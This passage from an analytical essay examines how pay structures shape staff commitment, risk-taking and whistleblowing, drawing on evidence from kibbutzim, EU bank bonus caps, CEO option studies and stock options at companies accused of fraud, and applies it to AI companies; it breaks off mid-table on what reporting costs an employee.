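Most kibbutzim began to pay members different amounts from the late 1990s. Abramitzky compared 184 kibbutzim, about 70 percent of the total, and ranked each on a four-step scale from full equal sharing to a "safety net", under which members keep much of what they earn. He measured wealth by fixed capital, credit ratings and the government's assessment of each kibbutz's finances. He measured ideology by votes for socialist parties and membership of the Artzi movement, the more socialist of the two main federations.

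A kibbutz one standard deviation richer than average had a 25.8 percent chance of keeping full equal sharing, compared with 13.6 percent for an average one. Its chance of ending up in the least equal group was 35.6 percent, compared with 56.8 percent. Belonging to the Artzi movement raised the chance of keeping equal sharing from 13.5 to 23 percent. Wealth alone explained 14 percent of the variation in equality, ideology alone 6 percent, and the two together 17 percent. Richer kibbutzim had lost fewer members while all kibbutzim still shared equally, but ideology had no measurable effect on exit.

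Abramitzky concludes that economic forces outweighed ideology. The finding about wealth is fairly convincing because the timing of a loan was partly luck, although badly run kibbutzim probably borrowed at worse moments and may have driven out skilled members for other reasons. The finding about ideology is weaker because votes and federations are rough measures of belief, and rough measures tend to make an effect look smaller than it is. Every kibbutz also began with far more socialist conviction than an ordinary employer, so comparing kibbutzim cannot show how long equal sharing would have lasted without that conviction. Most of the variation remains unexplained.

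Later events support Abramitzky, at least over the long run. In *Communal and Hybrid Kibbutzim*, Getz and Goldemberg (2026) counted 33 kibbutzim that were still communal (26) or hybrid (seven) at the end of 2025, or 12.5 percent of the total. There had been 39 five years earlier, and four of the 33 have decided to change. The share is 11 percent among former Artzi kibbutzim and 12 percent in the federation thought to be less ideological. Stronger socialism seems to have delayed differential pay by some years but not prevented it.

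Hybrid kibbutzim keep equal sharing for existing members but put everyone who joins on differential pay, so the equal group will shrink as its members age or switch. Even the kibbutzim that have changed completely still narrow income gaps. Palgi explains in *Kibbutz* that they collect a progressive tax from members for a mutual aid fund, which helps people with low incomes.

Members may have become more content to stay. According to the Jerusalem Institute, the share who often thought of leaving fell from 18 percent in 2002 to 7 percent in a later survey. But the kibbutzim also recovered financially, which alone could have made people less inclined to leave. Palgi and Orchan (2026), in *Survey of Public Opinion in the Kibbutzim in 2026*, report that 27 percent of respondents considered their kibbutz's economic position good in 2002 and 55 percent did in 2011.

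### What changes at an AI company

The engineer in the example would stay if attachment were worth $40,000 a year. If an AI researcher earns $1 million a year and a rival offers $10 million, mission and exit costs together would have to be worth $9 million a year to her. Some offers have been larger still, including Meta's nine-figure packages. She could probably accept without moving house or finding her children a new school. The kibbutzim also limited what members could earn elsewhere, by discouraging higher education for many years and later favoring subjects such as agronomy over law. An AI company cannot do that, because its rivals want the same skills it needs.

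Pay compression at an AI lab can't offer much insurance either, because an experienced researcher usually has a good idea of her market value when she signs, whereas the kibbutz founders agreed to share before they knew their own prospects.

The mission may matter far more to an AI researcher than socialism did to a kibbutz engineer in 1990. Someone who believes her work affects whether advanced AI goes well might turn down a great deal of money, especially if she already has plenty. The company needs this belief most in the people with the best outside offers, so average enthusiasm in a staff survey is a poor guide to whether they will stay. People also give up much less under fixed pay levels, like those at Anthropic, than under equal sharing, because the temptation to leave falls mainly on those who are much better than others at the same level.

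Unvested shares can discourage employees from leaving, as common property did on a kibbutz. The kibbutzim all looked committed to equality until they lost their money. Similarly, a company whose share price is rising can keep a narrow pay scale without losing many people, and its managers might credit the culture for retention that is due to the share price.

### Commitment and lock-in

Members may stay because they value the mission or because leaving would cost them too much, and low turnover alone does not show which. The difference matters when the organization does something its members think is wrong. Suppose the engineer earns $70,000 inside and could earn $110,000 outside, but stays because the mission is worth $50,000 a year to her. If she decides that the kibbutz has betrayed the mission, she loses that reason to stay and leaves for the higher salary, so managers who want to keep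 her have a reason to listen. If she stays only because leaving would cost her $50,000, managers can ignore her objections because she will stay whatever they do.

Lock-in also makes it riskier to annoy people in power. Without an exit cost, the cook would lose $30,000 a year if the others threw her out. With an exit cost of $50,000, she would lose $80,000. Because her outside options were already the weakest, she has the most to fear from speaking up.

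Kibbutzim rarely expelled anyone, but they had other ways to punish members. Abramitzky quotes a veteran of Degania who said that nobody spoke a word to one member who had shirked, but the atmosphere around him in the dining hall that evening was such that he left the next morning. A community can drive out a critic in the same way. Members' commitment to the cause may not protect the critic, because people who love a cause sometimes keep quiet about its failures or resent whoever brings them up.

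Shared ownership and a vote do not guarantee that members feel they have influence. Palgi and Orchan surveyed 1,963 kibbutz members, candidates and residents in February 2026, and 67 percent were satisfied with kibbutz life in general. Only 13 percent rated their influence on economic decisions as high, while 61 percent rated it as low. More than a quarter thought that senior people in their kibbutz abused their positions for personal gain in more than isolated cases. Most respondents lived in kibbutzim with differential pay, so the survey is weak evidence about equal sharing, but it shows that people can be happy to stay in a place they feel unable to influence. Seventy percent opposed transferring the general meeting's powers to management, so most still wanted a say.

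An AI company that wants its low turnover to reflect commitment could make leaving cheaper, for instance by shortening vesting periods and firmly promising that leavers keep their vested equity, whatever they say afterwards. OpenAI's exit agreements did the opposite by putting vested equity at risk. The company would probably lose some good people if leaving were cheaper, but the others' decision to stay would be better evidence of their commitment.

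## Bankers' bonuses: how the shape of pay changes risk-taking

The evidence from the cooperatives and kibbutzim, which limited top pay, is mostly about who left. Banking offers better evidence about risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed bonuses that rewarded bankers for quick gains and spared them the later losses, and in 2014 the European Union capped bonuses relative to salary. Britain dropped the cap in 2023, so economists can compare the effects of introducing and removing it. The cap clearly changed the form of bankers' pay, but nobody has shown that it made banks safer. Studies of chief executives and loan officers give firmer evidence that the shape of pay affects risk-taking, although most of them measure financial risk rather than danger to the public.

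### An option that makes a bad gamble attractive

Suppose a company must choose between two projects. The safe one would make each share worth $110. The risky one would make each share worth either $160 or $40, with equal odds. An employee holds an option to buy one share for $100, the strike price. She gains whatever the share is worth above $100, and lets the option lapse if the share is worth less.

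| | Safe project | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $110 | $160 | $40 | $100 |
| One option | $10 | $60 | $0 | $30 |

The gamble costs a shareholder $10 on average but triples the expected value of the option. Compared with the safe project, the employee and the shareholder could each gain $50, but the employee could lose only $10, while the shareholder could lose $70. A cash bonus that pays a share of profits above a target, and nothing below it, has the same convex shape. A limit on the payoff discourages gambling. If a profit cap limited everyone to $110 a share, a shareholder could only lose by gambling.

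### Why a larger stake can make people cautious

The example assumes that the employee cares only about averages. Most people are risk-averse, and someone with nearly all her wealth in one company has more to fear from a bad result than an investor who owns shares in hundreds.

Suppose the employee has savings of $200,000 and judges outcomes by proportional changes in her wealth, so doubling her money would please her as much as halving it would upset her. She then values a gamble with equal odds the same as a guaranteed sum equal to the square root of the product of the two outcomes. With 1,000 options, the safe project would leave her with $210,000. The gamble would leave her with $260,000 or $200,000, which she values the same as a guaranteed sum of about $228,000, so she prefers the gamble. With 100,000 options, the safe project would leave her with $1.2 million. The gamble would leave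 her with $6.2 million or $200,000, which she values the same as a guaranteed sum of about $1.11 million, so she prefers the safe project.

If W is her savings in dollars and n the number of options, she prefers the gamble when

W(W + 60n) > (W + 10n)²

which simplifies to n < 0.4W. She becomes cautious above 80,000 options, the point at which the safe project would make her options worth four times her savings. If she could sell some of her stake in a tender offer and put the money elsewhere, she would be freer to object to a gamble but also more willing to take one with the rest.

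*How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) calls these two forces the convexity effect and the magnification effect, following the economist Stephen Ross. A larger option grant strengthens both, so theory alone cannot predict whether it will make someone take more risk.

### Chief executives with more options

Comparing companies that grant many options with companies that grant few doesn't settle the question either, because a board with risky plans may choose options for that reason. Shue and Townsend instead used the timing of option grants to American chief executives from 1992 to 2010. Many boards set grants for about two years at a time. When a board fixed the value of the yearly grant, that value usually stayed flat within each period and jumped at the start of the next. If an executive's earlier periods had begun in 1990 and 1992, they predicted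 a new one in 1994, whether or not the board kept to the schedule. New grants were about 15 percent larger in the predicted years, for reasons that probably had little to do with the company's prospects then.

A second test used companies whose boards fixed the number of options an executive received each year. If the share price rises by 20 percent, an executive promised 28,128 options a year, initially worth $1 million, receives a grant worth $1.2 million. An executive promised $1 million worth of options receives fewer options, still worth $1 million. When share prices rose across an industry, chief executives promised a fixed number of options therefore got a larger increase in option pay than those promised a fixed value, without doing anything to earn it.

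The two tests gave similar results. A 10 percent larger grant made a company's share price 2.8 to 4.2 percent more volatile. In predicted years when the grant fell, volatility did not change significantly, which suggests that the options caused the increase. On average, the convex payoff of options increased risk-taking more than executives' caution reduced it. But borrowing accounted for nearly half of the extra volatility, and Shue and Townsend found no clear effect on investment. An AI company could borrow more without becoming less careful about its models.

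Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, studied how executives respond to a risk outside their control. When the American government adds a chemical to its list of known carcinogens, companies whose workers have already handled it suddenly face possible lawsuits and regulation. A typical liability is about 5 percent of a company's assets. They compared 143 companies in affected industries with 341 similar companies in other industries. After a listing, the variance of the affected companies' share returns rose by about 60 percent.

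Gormley and colleagues measured convexity by vega, the number of dollars a chief executive gains when the volatility of the share price rises by 0.01. They calculated it from the shares and options that executives already held when the news came, so the new danger could not have influenced it. Where vega was one standard deviation higher, the variance rose by 50 percent more. Executives with more convex pay cut debt and research spending less, built up less cash and made fewer acquisitions aimed at spreading risk.

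The danger also led boards to grant less convex pay after a listing, and chief executives to exercise about $2 million more in options that year than their counterparts elsewhere. A simple correlation between options and risk could therefore arise because options affect risk or the reverse.

The cautious executives in this study protected the company's finances and their own wealth, but nothing the study measured made the exposed workers any healthier, so their caution should not be equated with safety. Some of the caution also cost shareholders money, because investors marked down companies that bought unrelated businesses.

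### Loan officers who paid for bad loans

Both studies are about people at the top, but Cole, Kanz and Klapper's *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* tested 206 loan officers from Indian banks, who made 14,369 decisions on real applications for small-business loans. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. Each session covered six applications: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one that the lender had turned down. The typical participant had ten years' experience and could expect to earn about one and a half times the usual hourly wage in the experiment.

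The researchers varied how they paid the officers. The ordinary scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 rupees for declining. A steeper scheme rewarded good loans and charged officers for defaults. A volume scheme paid a bonus for every loan they approved.

Under the steeper scheme, officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that later defaulted, and the profit on each approved loan rose by between $149 and $176, or nearly 3 percent of the median loan. They approved only slightly fewer loans overall. Under the volume scheme, the approval rate rose about 8 percentage points, from 71 percent. So strong incentives don't have to make people reckless. The officers with the most at stake became more discerning because they lost money on bad loans as well as making it on good ones.

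The officers also rated each applicant's riskiness. These ratings did not affect their pay, but under the volume scheme they still rated applicants as safer, by about 0.16 standard deviations. Cole and colleagues could not determine whether the officers had looked less carefully, wanted to justify their approvals or had persuaded themselves. In each case, a manager who saw only the ratings would have thought the loans were better than they were. This may be the most relevant result for an AI company, where staff who would profit from a launch may also help to assess its risks. A bank, though, usually learns within months that a loan is bad and knows who approved it, which makes its task easier than an AI company's.

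### Shares in a bank that runs on borrowed money

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann argued in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010) that even ordinary shares can give bank executives a reason to gamble, because a bank's money is mostly borrowed. A bank with assets of $100 billion and debts of $95 billion has $5 billion left for shareholders. If it took a gamble that would leave its assets worth either $110 billion or $85 billion, with equal odds, the assets would lose $2.5 billion on average. But the shareholders would end up with $15 billion or nothing, an average of $7.5 billion, because lenders or taxpayers would bear the last $10 billion of any loss. A share in such a bank works like an option on its assets, so paying executives in shares would give them the same interest in the gamble as shareholders.

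The economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz tested how bank CEOs' incentives related to their banks' results in the crisis. Banks whose CEOs had incentives more closely tied to shareholders' wealth did worse, according to the summary in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2018). Those CEOs did not reduce their holdings before the crash, and they lost heavily.

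Executives who knew that a crash was coming would have sold their shares, so these executives probably misjudged the risk rather than knowingly gambling at other people's expense. But if Bebchuk and Spamann are right, we would expect poor results at the banks whose chiefs were most closely aligned with shareholders. The loan officers' ratings also suggest that people can take a bet because their pay makes it attractive, without realizing that pay is the reason.

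Other research is divided. Colonnello and colleagues cite one study in which equity incentives were especially likely to raise the risk of default at heavily indebted banks, and another in which institutions whose chief executives had more short-term incentives held more subprime mortgages. Both support Bebchuk and Spamann. But *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of highly rated mortgage securities that found no relation between a bank's holdings and its chief executive's incentives. The crisis showed at least that a large personal stake does not ensure good judgment. An AI founder who is confident that a model is safe may release it even if she stands to lose a great deal.

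### The European Union's bonus cap

From January 2014, a banker's variable pay in the European Union could not exceed fixed pay, or twice fixed pay if shareholders agreed. The rule covered "material risk takers", including senior managers and some traders. Fortune (2024) noted that the group could also include risk managers and compliance staff, whose job is to restrain the others. The rule did not limit total pay, so a bank could pay any bonus if it also paid a high enough salary.

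Suppose a banker earns a salary of €500,000 and a bonus of up to €1.5 million. A bonus cap of twice fixed pay rules this out, but the bank can keep the same €2 million maximum by raising the salary to €667,000 and cutting the largest bonus to €1.33 million. In a bad year with no bonus, the banker earns €167,000 more than before.

Banks responded to the bonus cap in much the same way. Colonnello and colleagues collected executives' contracts from 2010 to 2016 at 45 large banks in 14 countries. They compared executives whose maximum bonus had exceeded twice their fixed pay in 2013 with those whose contracts already complied. The banks raised the affected executives' fixed pay and lowered their maximum bonuses, so their expected total pay did not change significantly. A Bank of England study of six major banks, reported by Fortune (2022), also found that the cap shifted pay toward salaries without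 changing the total.

Colonnello and colleagues found no significant rise in voluntary departures among the affected executives, although bankers had warned that the best people would leave. The more skilled and experienced executives were no more likely to go. Overall turnover did rise, mainly because chief executives left banks that were performing badly, which looks more like dismissal than a choice to leave. California's city managers quit much more often after their pay fell, and the difference makes sense because the banks had made up for the lost bonuses. The bonus cap is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if a company cut total pay.

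The effect on risk is harder to establish. A working paper by Colonnello and colleagues found that several measures of risk rose at affected banks, and suggested that higher guaranteed salaries had insured executives against the results of their decisions. The published version, *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023), is more cautious, describing the evidence as "only suggestive" and reporting no reduction in risk-taking. Europe was also recovering from a debt crisis and introducing stricter bank capital rules at the time, and either could have obscured a modest benefit from the cap.

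De Angelis and colleagues argue that the cap weakened competition for staff, because no bank under it could outbid the others with a huge bonus. After 2014, pay per employee fell by about 10 percent at British banks and 19 percent at other European banks, relative to American banks. But the study's own data give reason to doubt that the cap caused this. Most of the other European banks already paid average bonuses well below the cap, while British banks had to change their practices drastically, so the cap should have reduced pay more in Britain. The European banks were also shrinking, which may explain much of the fall.

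### What happened after Britain removed the cap

British regulators disliked the cap for reasons besides competition with New York. Higher salaries left banks less able to cut costs in bad times, and the regulators thought the cap had harmed banks' "safety and soundness", according to S&P Global (2023). A bank can also reduce or withhold a banker's bonus if the banker took too much risk, which it can't do with a salary. In a statement reprinted by Markets Media, the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the regulators, said the cap had limited the proportion of pay that banks could adjust in this way.

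The government announced in September 2022 that it would abolish the cap, and the change took effect on October 31, 2023. Not all bankers welcomed it. One senior dealmaker, quoted by De Angelis and colleagues, said that "fixed allowances have been good to us". But Barclays told its senior bankers that they could earn bonuses of up to ten times their salary.

De Angelis and colleagues compared British banks with banks in the European Union, where the cap still applies, using pay data up to 2025. Total pay for top managers at British banks rose by about 19 percent, or $2.5 million each, relative to that of their European counterparts. Their variable pay rose by 32 percent and their fixed pay fell by 15 percent. Other senior managers gained about 17 percent in total. Staff below them gained about $65,000 each, and the balance between their salary and bonus did not change significantly.

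Banks also returned to their earlier pay habits after the cap was lifted. The ratio of variable to fixed pay for top managers rose nearly twice as much at banks that had relied heavily on bonuses in 2013 as at other banks. The cap had restrained these banks for almost a decade without changing how they preferred to pay people. A company that hopes to change its culture through a pay rule should probably not expect the change to last once the rule is removed.

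Critics' worst fears about risk have not come true so far. Compared with European banks, British banks saw no significant rise in the price of insurance against their default or in the size of their worst daily stock market losses, though there are faint signs of a rise in the price of default insurance since early 2025. British banks did borrow more, and their beta, which measures how strongly a share price moves with the whole market, rose by 0.2 to 0.3. De Angelis and colleagues explain the pattern by which risks an executive can hedge. An executive with convex pay can offset exposure to the whole market in her own investments, but she can't do the same for risk specific to her bank, so she has more reason to add market risk.

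There are reasons to doubt this result. The stock market analysis includes only six British banks. Beta and borrowing both rose after the 2022 announcement, a year before any bank could change its bonuses, and the same announcement included tax cuts that set off turmoil in British markets. De Angelis and colleagues think managers acted in anticipation of the change, and point out that the rise in beta lasted while the turmoil was brief. But Colonnello and colleagues report that beta also rose at affected banks when the cap was introduced. Higher salaries might have encouraged risk in 2014 and larger bonuses in 2023, but other events seem at least as likely to have moved beta both times.

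Shareholders appear to have gained nothing from the change. British banks' share prices did not improve relative to those of European banks, and their return on equity fell by about 2.6 percentage points. City AM's *Wall Street bankers' bonuses leapfrog City in 'less impressive' year* reports that London's average bonus overtook Wall Street's in 2024, at $149,000 against $145,800, but fell behind again the next year.

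### Making bankers wait, and taking money back

Deferral means holding back part of a bonus for some years, so that the bank can cancel it if losses appear. Since 2011, European rules have required banks to defer at least 40 percent of variable pay for at least three years. Banks must also pay at least half of variable pay in shares or something similar. Under the minimum deferral terms, a banker who makes a bad loan gets 60 percent of her bonus at once and the rest by the end of year three. If the loan fails in year five, the bank can recover the bonus only through a clawback.

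Britain required deferral from 2010. The economists Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna found that British banks' contribution to risk in the financial system then fell relative to that of other British companies, but De Angelis and colleagues note that the effect disappears when British banks are compared with European or American banks. Since other countries were tightening their rules too, the fall may have had little to do with Britain's deferral rule. Kleymenova and Tuna also found signs that the rule made it harder for banks to keep their chief executives.

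Delaying pay also has drawbacks. The Bank of England's study found some evidence that longer deferral raised total pay, presumably because bankers wanted compensation for the delay. In the Indian experiment, a delay of only three months weakened the incentive to look carefully. When officers had to pay to see extra parts of an application, the steeper scheme led them to buy about 1.2 more parts than the ordinary scheme did if the reward came immediately, but no more than usual if it came three months later. This fits James Reason's doubts about whether delayed rewards change behavior at work. However, loans that officers approved under a volume bonus were more profitable when the bonus came later, perhaps because a distant bonus was less tempting.

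Cole and colleagues also tested something close to a clawback by giving some officers 200 rupees at the start, which they could lose by making bad decisions. These officers seemed to review loans more carefully and approve fewer of them, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. A real clawback would involve much larger sums, although the bank would have to recover the money from someone who may have spent it or left.

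A clawback may also need a limit on bonuses to work well. Colonnello and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which clawbacks curb excessive risk at a bank that is too big to fail only if regulators also limit how steeply pay rises with results. Otherwise shareholders, who benefit from the risk, can offer executives enough extra pay for good results to outweigh the threat of a clawback. Even a cap like the European Union's may not be enough, because a bank can keep the bonus under the limit but pay all of it for a small improvement in results.

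British regulators recently shortened the time bankers must wait for deferred bonuses. Senior managers used to wait up to seven years. The regulators first proposed five years for them and four for other risk takers, but the final rules, from October 2025, set a minimum of four years for everyone and let senior managers receive their bonuses gradually from the start, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* adds that banks should tie bonuses more closely to failures of risk management. The regulator Sam Woods said the rules would cut red tape without encouraging reckless pay, according to FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years*. It is too early to tell whether he is right, because the rules apply to bonuses for 2025 and later and to older awards that had not yet vested.

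### Product recalls, and harm that no share price includes

Volatile share prices and bad loans mainly hurt people who have money in a company. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied harm to customers in *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), which covers companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies that paid their chief executives more in options were more likely to have product recalls and had more of them. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives. This study is the closest of these to AI safety but also among the weakest on cause and effect, because companies with riskier products may choose to pay in options. A recall can also show that a company was careful enough to find a fault and admit it.

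A recall at least costs the company money. With advanced AI, much of the harm could fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion is considering an early release. It would raise the company's value to $110 billion, unless it caused an accident that destroyed the company and did $2 trillion of damage to everyone else. If p is the probability of the accident, shareholders gain on average when

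110(1 − p) > 100

and so they would accept a risk of up to 9.1 percent. Counting everyone's losses, the release is worthwhile only when

10(1 − p) > 2,100p

or when the risk is below 0.47 percent. Now take an employee with $200,000 in savings and $1 million in shares, who is as risk-averse as the one in the earlier example. She would accept a risk of up to about 4.3 percent. Her caution halves the risk that shareholders would accept, but she would still approve a release about nine times as dangerous as the public should allow.

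She holds ordinary shares, so the problem would remain if the company stopped granting options. Bebchuk and Spamann's point about banks applies more strongly here, because the losses that fall on others are much larger relative to the company. Banks' risk-taking is also limited from outside, by lenders who charge more when they expect a default and regulators who require banks to hold capital against losses. De Angelis and colleagues suggest that stricter capital rules may be why larger bonuses have not yet led to more extreme losses. If an AI company's bonuses encouraged it to endanger outsiders, this might not show in its share price or borrowing costs.

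Most AI staff also have less power over risk than a chief executive, who can decide to borrow a billion dollars, and their position is closer to a loan officer's. An engineer may decide how hard to look for a dangerous flaw and how serious to call it, and the Indian experiment suggests that a reward for approval could distort both judgments. A bonus for launching on schedule would create that problem directly. Shares have a weaker effect, because one engineer's report rarely moves the price unless it could delay an important release.

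The bonus cap also covered every bank in the European Union, so banks there could limit bonuses without fearing that another EU bank would outbid them. An AI company that limits its own bonuses has no such protection. If it raises salaries to compensate, as the banks did, it will probably keep its staff but have less pay to withhold when someone ignores a danger.

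## Employee stock options and whistleblowing at 663 companies

Most employees affect a company's risks mainly through what they report, unlike chief executives and loan officers, who take risks themselves. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to people who can act on it, inside or outside the organization. Public whistleblowing tends to lower the share price, so staff who own shares or options have a reason to keep quiet. The best-known evidence comes from American companies whose shareholders accused them of misreporting their accounts. Those that gave ordinary staff more options were less likely to have a whistleblower. Nobody has shown that the options caused the silence, though, and for most employees the risk of dismissal probably matters more than a fall in the share price.

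### Grants before, during and after the misreporting

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, used a Stanford database of class action lawsuits to find companies that had allegedly misreported their finances between 1996 and 2011. According to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), they found 784 cases at 663 companies, covering 1,243 years of alleged violations. The control group was every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation. This group includes many companies that differ from the accused ones in industry, size and growth.

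Cydney Posner, who writes about securities law, gives the study's averages for options granted to rank-and-file employees.

| Companies | Period | Options granted, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Accused companies | Before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies | During the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies | After discovery | 1.67% |
| Control companies | | 1.62% |
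| Accused, with a whistleblower | During the misreporting | 1.37% |
| Accused, without a whistleblower | During the misreporting | 2.44% |

While they were misreporting, the accused companies granted 54 percent more options than the control companies. But they had granted 34 percent more before the misreporting began, so well over half of the gap already existed. Comparing each company with itself is more informative, and shows that grants rose by about 15 percent when the misreporting started and fell by a third after it came to light.

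Companies without a whistleblower granted 78 percent more options than companies with one. Their employees also held more options from earlier years, equal to 6.14 percent of the company's shares compared with 3.47 percent. Only about 10 percent of the companies had a whistleblower, according to Morris (2017) in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, so the lower averages come from perhaps 65 or 70 companies. The whistleblower comparison also seems to use a slightly different sample or period, because neither group's average for options granted reaches the 2.49 percent average for all the accused companies.

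### Sloan's criticism

In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan (2016) called this evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for research that could rule out other explanations. Call and colleagues had also described it as "circumstantial", because they could not observe why employees did or did not report. The Wall Street Journal reported a stronger claim from one of the three researchers, that companies "compensate you for not speaking up".

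A boom in the share price could explain much of the pattern. A company whose shares are rising fast may pay more in options because employees want them, and may also misreport to keep the price up. Research by Bergman and Jenter, cited in Scheetz, Wall and Wilson's *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, suggests that companies pay in options when employees are too optimistic about the company's value. Once the misreporting is revealed, the price falls and options become less appealing. Grants would then rise and fall as they did here even if no manager was trying to buy silence.

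Call and colleagues measured option grants as a share of the company rather than in dollars, which partly answers this objection. If the share price doubles and a company keeps the dollar value of its grants the same, it will grant half as many options, so a high price alone should have lowered their measure. A boom also doesn't obviously explain why, among the accused companies, those that granted fewer options had more whistleblowers.

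Differences between industries might explain the link between options and whistleblowing. American law lets people who report fraud against the government share in the money the government recovers, and some of the study's whistleblowers brought such cases. These frauds are common in health care, where companies may grant fewer options than technology companies do. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, found that financial rewards help explain which employees reveal fraud. If rewards were larger in industries that granted few options, options would appear to prevent whistleblowing even if they had no effect. Statistical adjustments for industry can reduce this problem but may not remove it.

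Granting options to everyone would also be an odd and expensive way for a manager to buy silence, since most employees never see the accounts. New options are a poor bribe as well. If false accounts have raised a share price to $100 when the true value is $60, a new option with a strike price of $100 gains nothing unless the price rises further, and it becomes worthless if the truth comes out before the employee can use it. An old option with a strike price of $50 is worth $50 today and would be worth only $10 after the truth came out. The old option gives its holder a much stronger reason to keep quiet, so the figures on total holdings are more persuasive than those on new grants.

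The study may understate the effect of options because, as Morris points out, its sample includes only companies that got caught. If options silence people effectively, the companies that granted the most may never have been sued. The study may also overstate the effect because it counted only reports to regulators and the media. Employees with options may have complained to their managers instead, which the study would have recorded as silence.

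For an AI company, the effect of granting equity matters more than managers' motives for granting it. AI companies use equity to recruit and keep employees, but it could discourage them from speaking up even if nobody intends it to.

### The accountants who could see the books

Better evidence comes from accounting staff, the people most likely to notice false accounts. Christopher Armstrong and colleagues describe pay records for individual accounting staff at 384 American companies from 2000 to 2004 in *How Accounting Employees' Incentives Affect Financial Reporting Quality* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). Companies that paid their accountants more produced better financial reports. There was some evidence that reports were worse where more of the accountants' pay depended on profits or the share price. Both patterns were stronger where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting.

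Good companies may both pay accountants well and produce better reports, so Armstrong and colleagues also looked at the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which imposed minimum standards on company accounts. Companies with poor accounting before the law had to hire more accountants and pay them more. Reports improved most where accountants' pay rose most. The law forced these companies to make other changes at the same time, which may also have improved their reports, but this is still stronger evidence than a simple correlation. It also suggests that the form of pay can matter separately from the amount. A company could pay its checkers a generous salary without giving them a large financial stake in what they check.

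Options may also encourage ordinary staff to help make results look better. Holderness and colleagues found that companies with more rank-and-file options did more real earnings management, such as giving customers overly lenient credit or producing more goods than the company needed (*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). More options were not associated with more manipulation of accounting judgments, which fewer ordinary employees control. The link with real earnings management was stronger in companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price, and weaker where boards were more independent. Much of this behavior is legal, so a whistleblower would have little to report.

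### Experiments on stock pay and the intention to report

In an experiment, researchers can change how people are paid while keeping the company and the fraud the same. Scheetz and colleagues recruited 211 people who had received stock options, mostly managers and executives. Each read about a department manager who discovers that a division manager is recording expenses as assets, which inflates profits. Options make up about 80 percent of the department manager's pay. The first 25 percent of the options vested either the next day or in four years. The share price was $30, and the strike price was either $20, which would make exercising the options profitable, or $40, which would not. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

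People with valuable options about to vest were the most willing to report, with an average of 6.04, though they should have been the least willing if options simply buy silence. The average was 5.80 when the options were not yet valuable and vested in four years, and roughly 5.4 to 5.5 in the other two groups. Perhaps people with something to lose wanted to stop the fraud before it did more damage. They may also have planned to sell before reporting. Of those whose options were about to vest, 65 percent said they would sell after discovering the fraud, and 85 percent of the participants who answered a further question knew that this was insider trading. But the people who intended to sell were no more likely to report than the others, which counts against the second explanation.

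Scheetz and colleagues also compared the option holders with a control group of 216 salaried employees. The option holders averaged 5.69 and the control group 5.85, a statistically insignificant difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers concluded that their results supported Sloan more than Call and colleagues. However, 57 percent of the control group had held stock options, so the experiment did not really compare people with and without experience of options.

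Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared restricted stock, which the owner cannot sell for some time, with shares the owner can sell at once. When large rewards for whistleblowing were available, managers with restricted stock were more likely to report. Without large rewards, restricted stock could make a whistleblowing system less effective. A manager who can't sell will bear the whole fall in price if she reports, so she may need a reward to offset it, while a manager who can sell can do so quietly before anyone else finds out.

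The result may also depend on the kind of company. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (Scheetz, 2021) found that people in public companies tended to be more willing to report when their restricted stock vested further in the future, while people in private companies were less willing. Findings about listed companies therefore may not apply to a private AI company whose staff can sell shares only in an occasional tender offer.

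Rewards for whistleblowing seem to work, at least in the laboratory. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) studied lawbreaking that benefits a company at the public's expense. They found that money made people significantly more likely to report it and did little to weaken their other motives, such as the wish for social approval.

This evidence is weak where it relies on what people say they would do. *Business Ethics in Organizations* (2016) warns that stated intentions to report differ widely from actual reporting. The option holders in Scheetz and colleagues' experiment gave average answers near the top of the scale, whereas nine in ten of the accused companies had no whistleblower. Most employees at those companies probably knew nothing, but some very likely knew and kept quiet.

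### What reporting costs someone with $5 million in shares

Bowen, Call and Rajgopal studied public whistleblowing allegations and found that the accused company's share price fell 2.8 percent on average. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $140,000 from such a fall, but she could lose far more if the company dismissed her.

Suppose $3 million of her shares have vested and $2 million have not. She earns $300,000 a year. If she were dismissed, she would be out of work for a year and then earn $100,000 a year less for five years.

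| | She keeps her job | The company dismisses her |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of 2.8% in the shares she keeps | $140,000 | $84,000 |
| Unvested shares she forfeits | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Lost earnings | $0 | $800,000 |
| Total | $140,000 | $2,884,000 |

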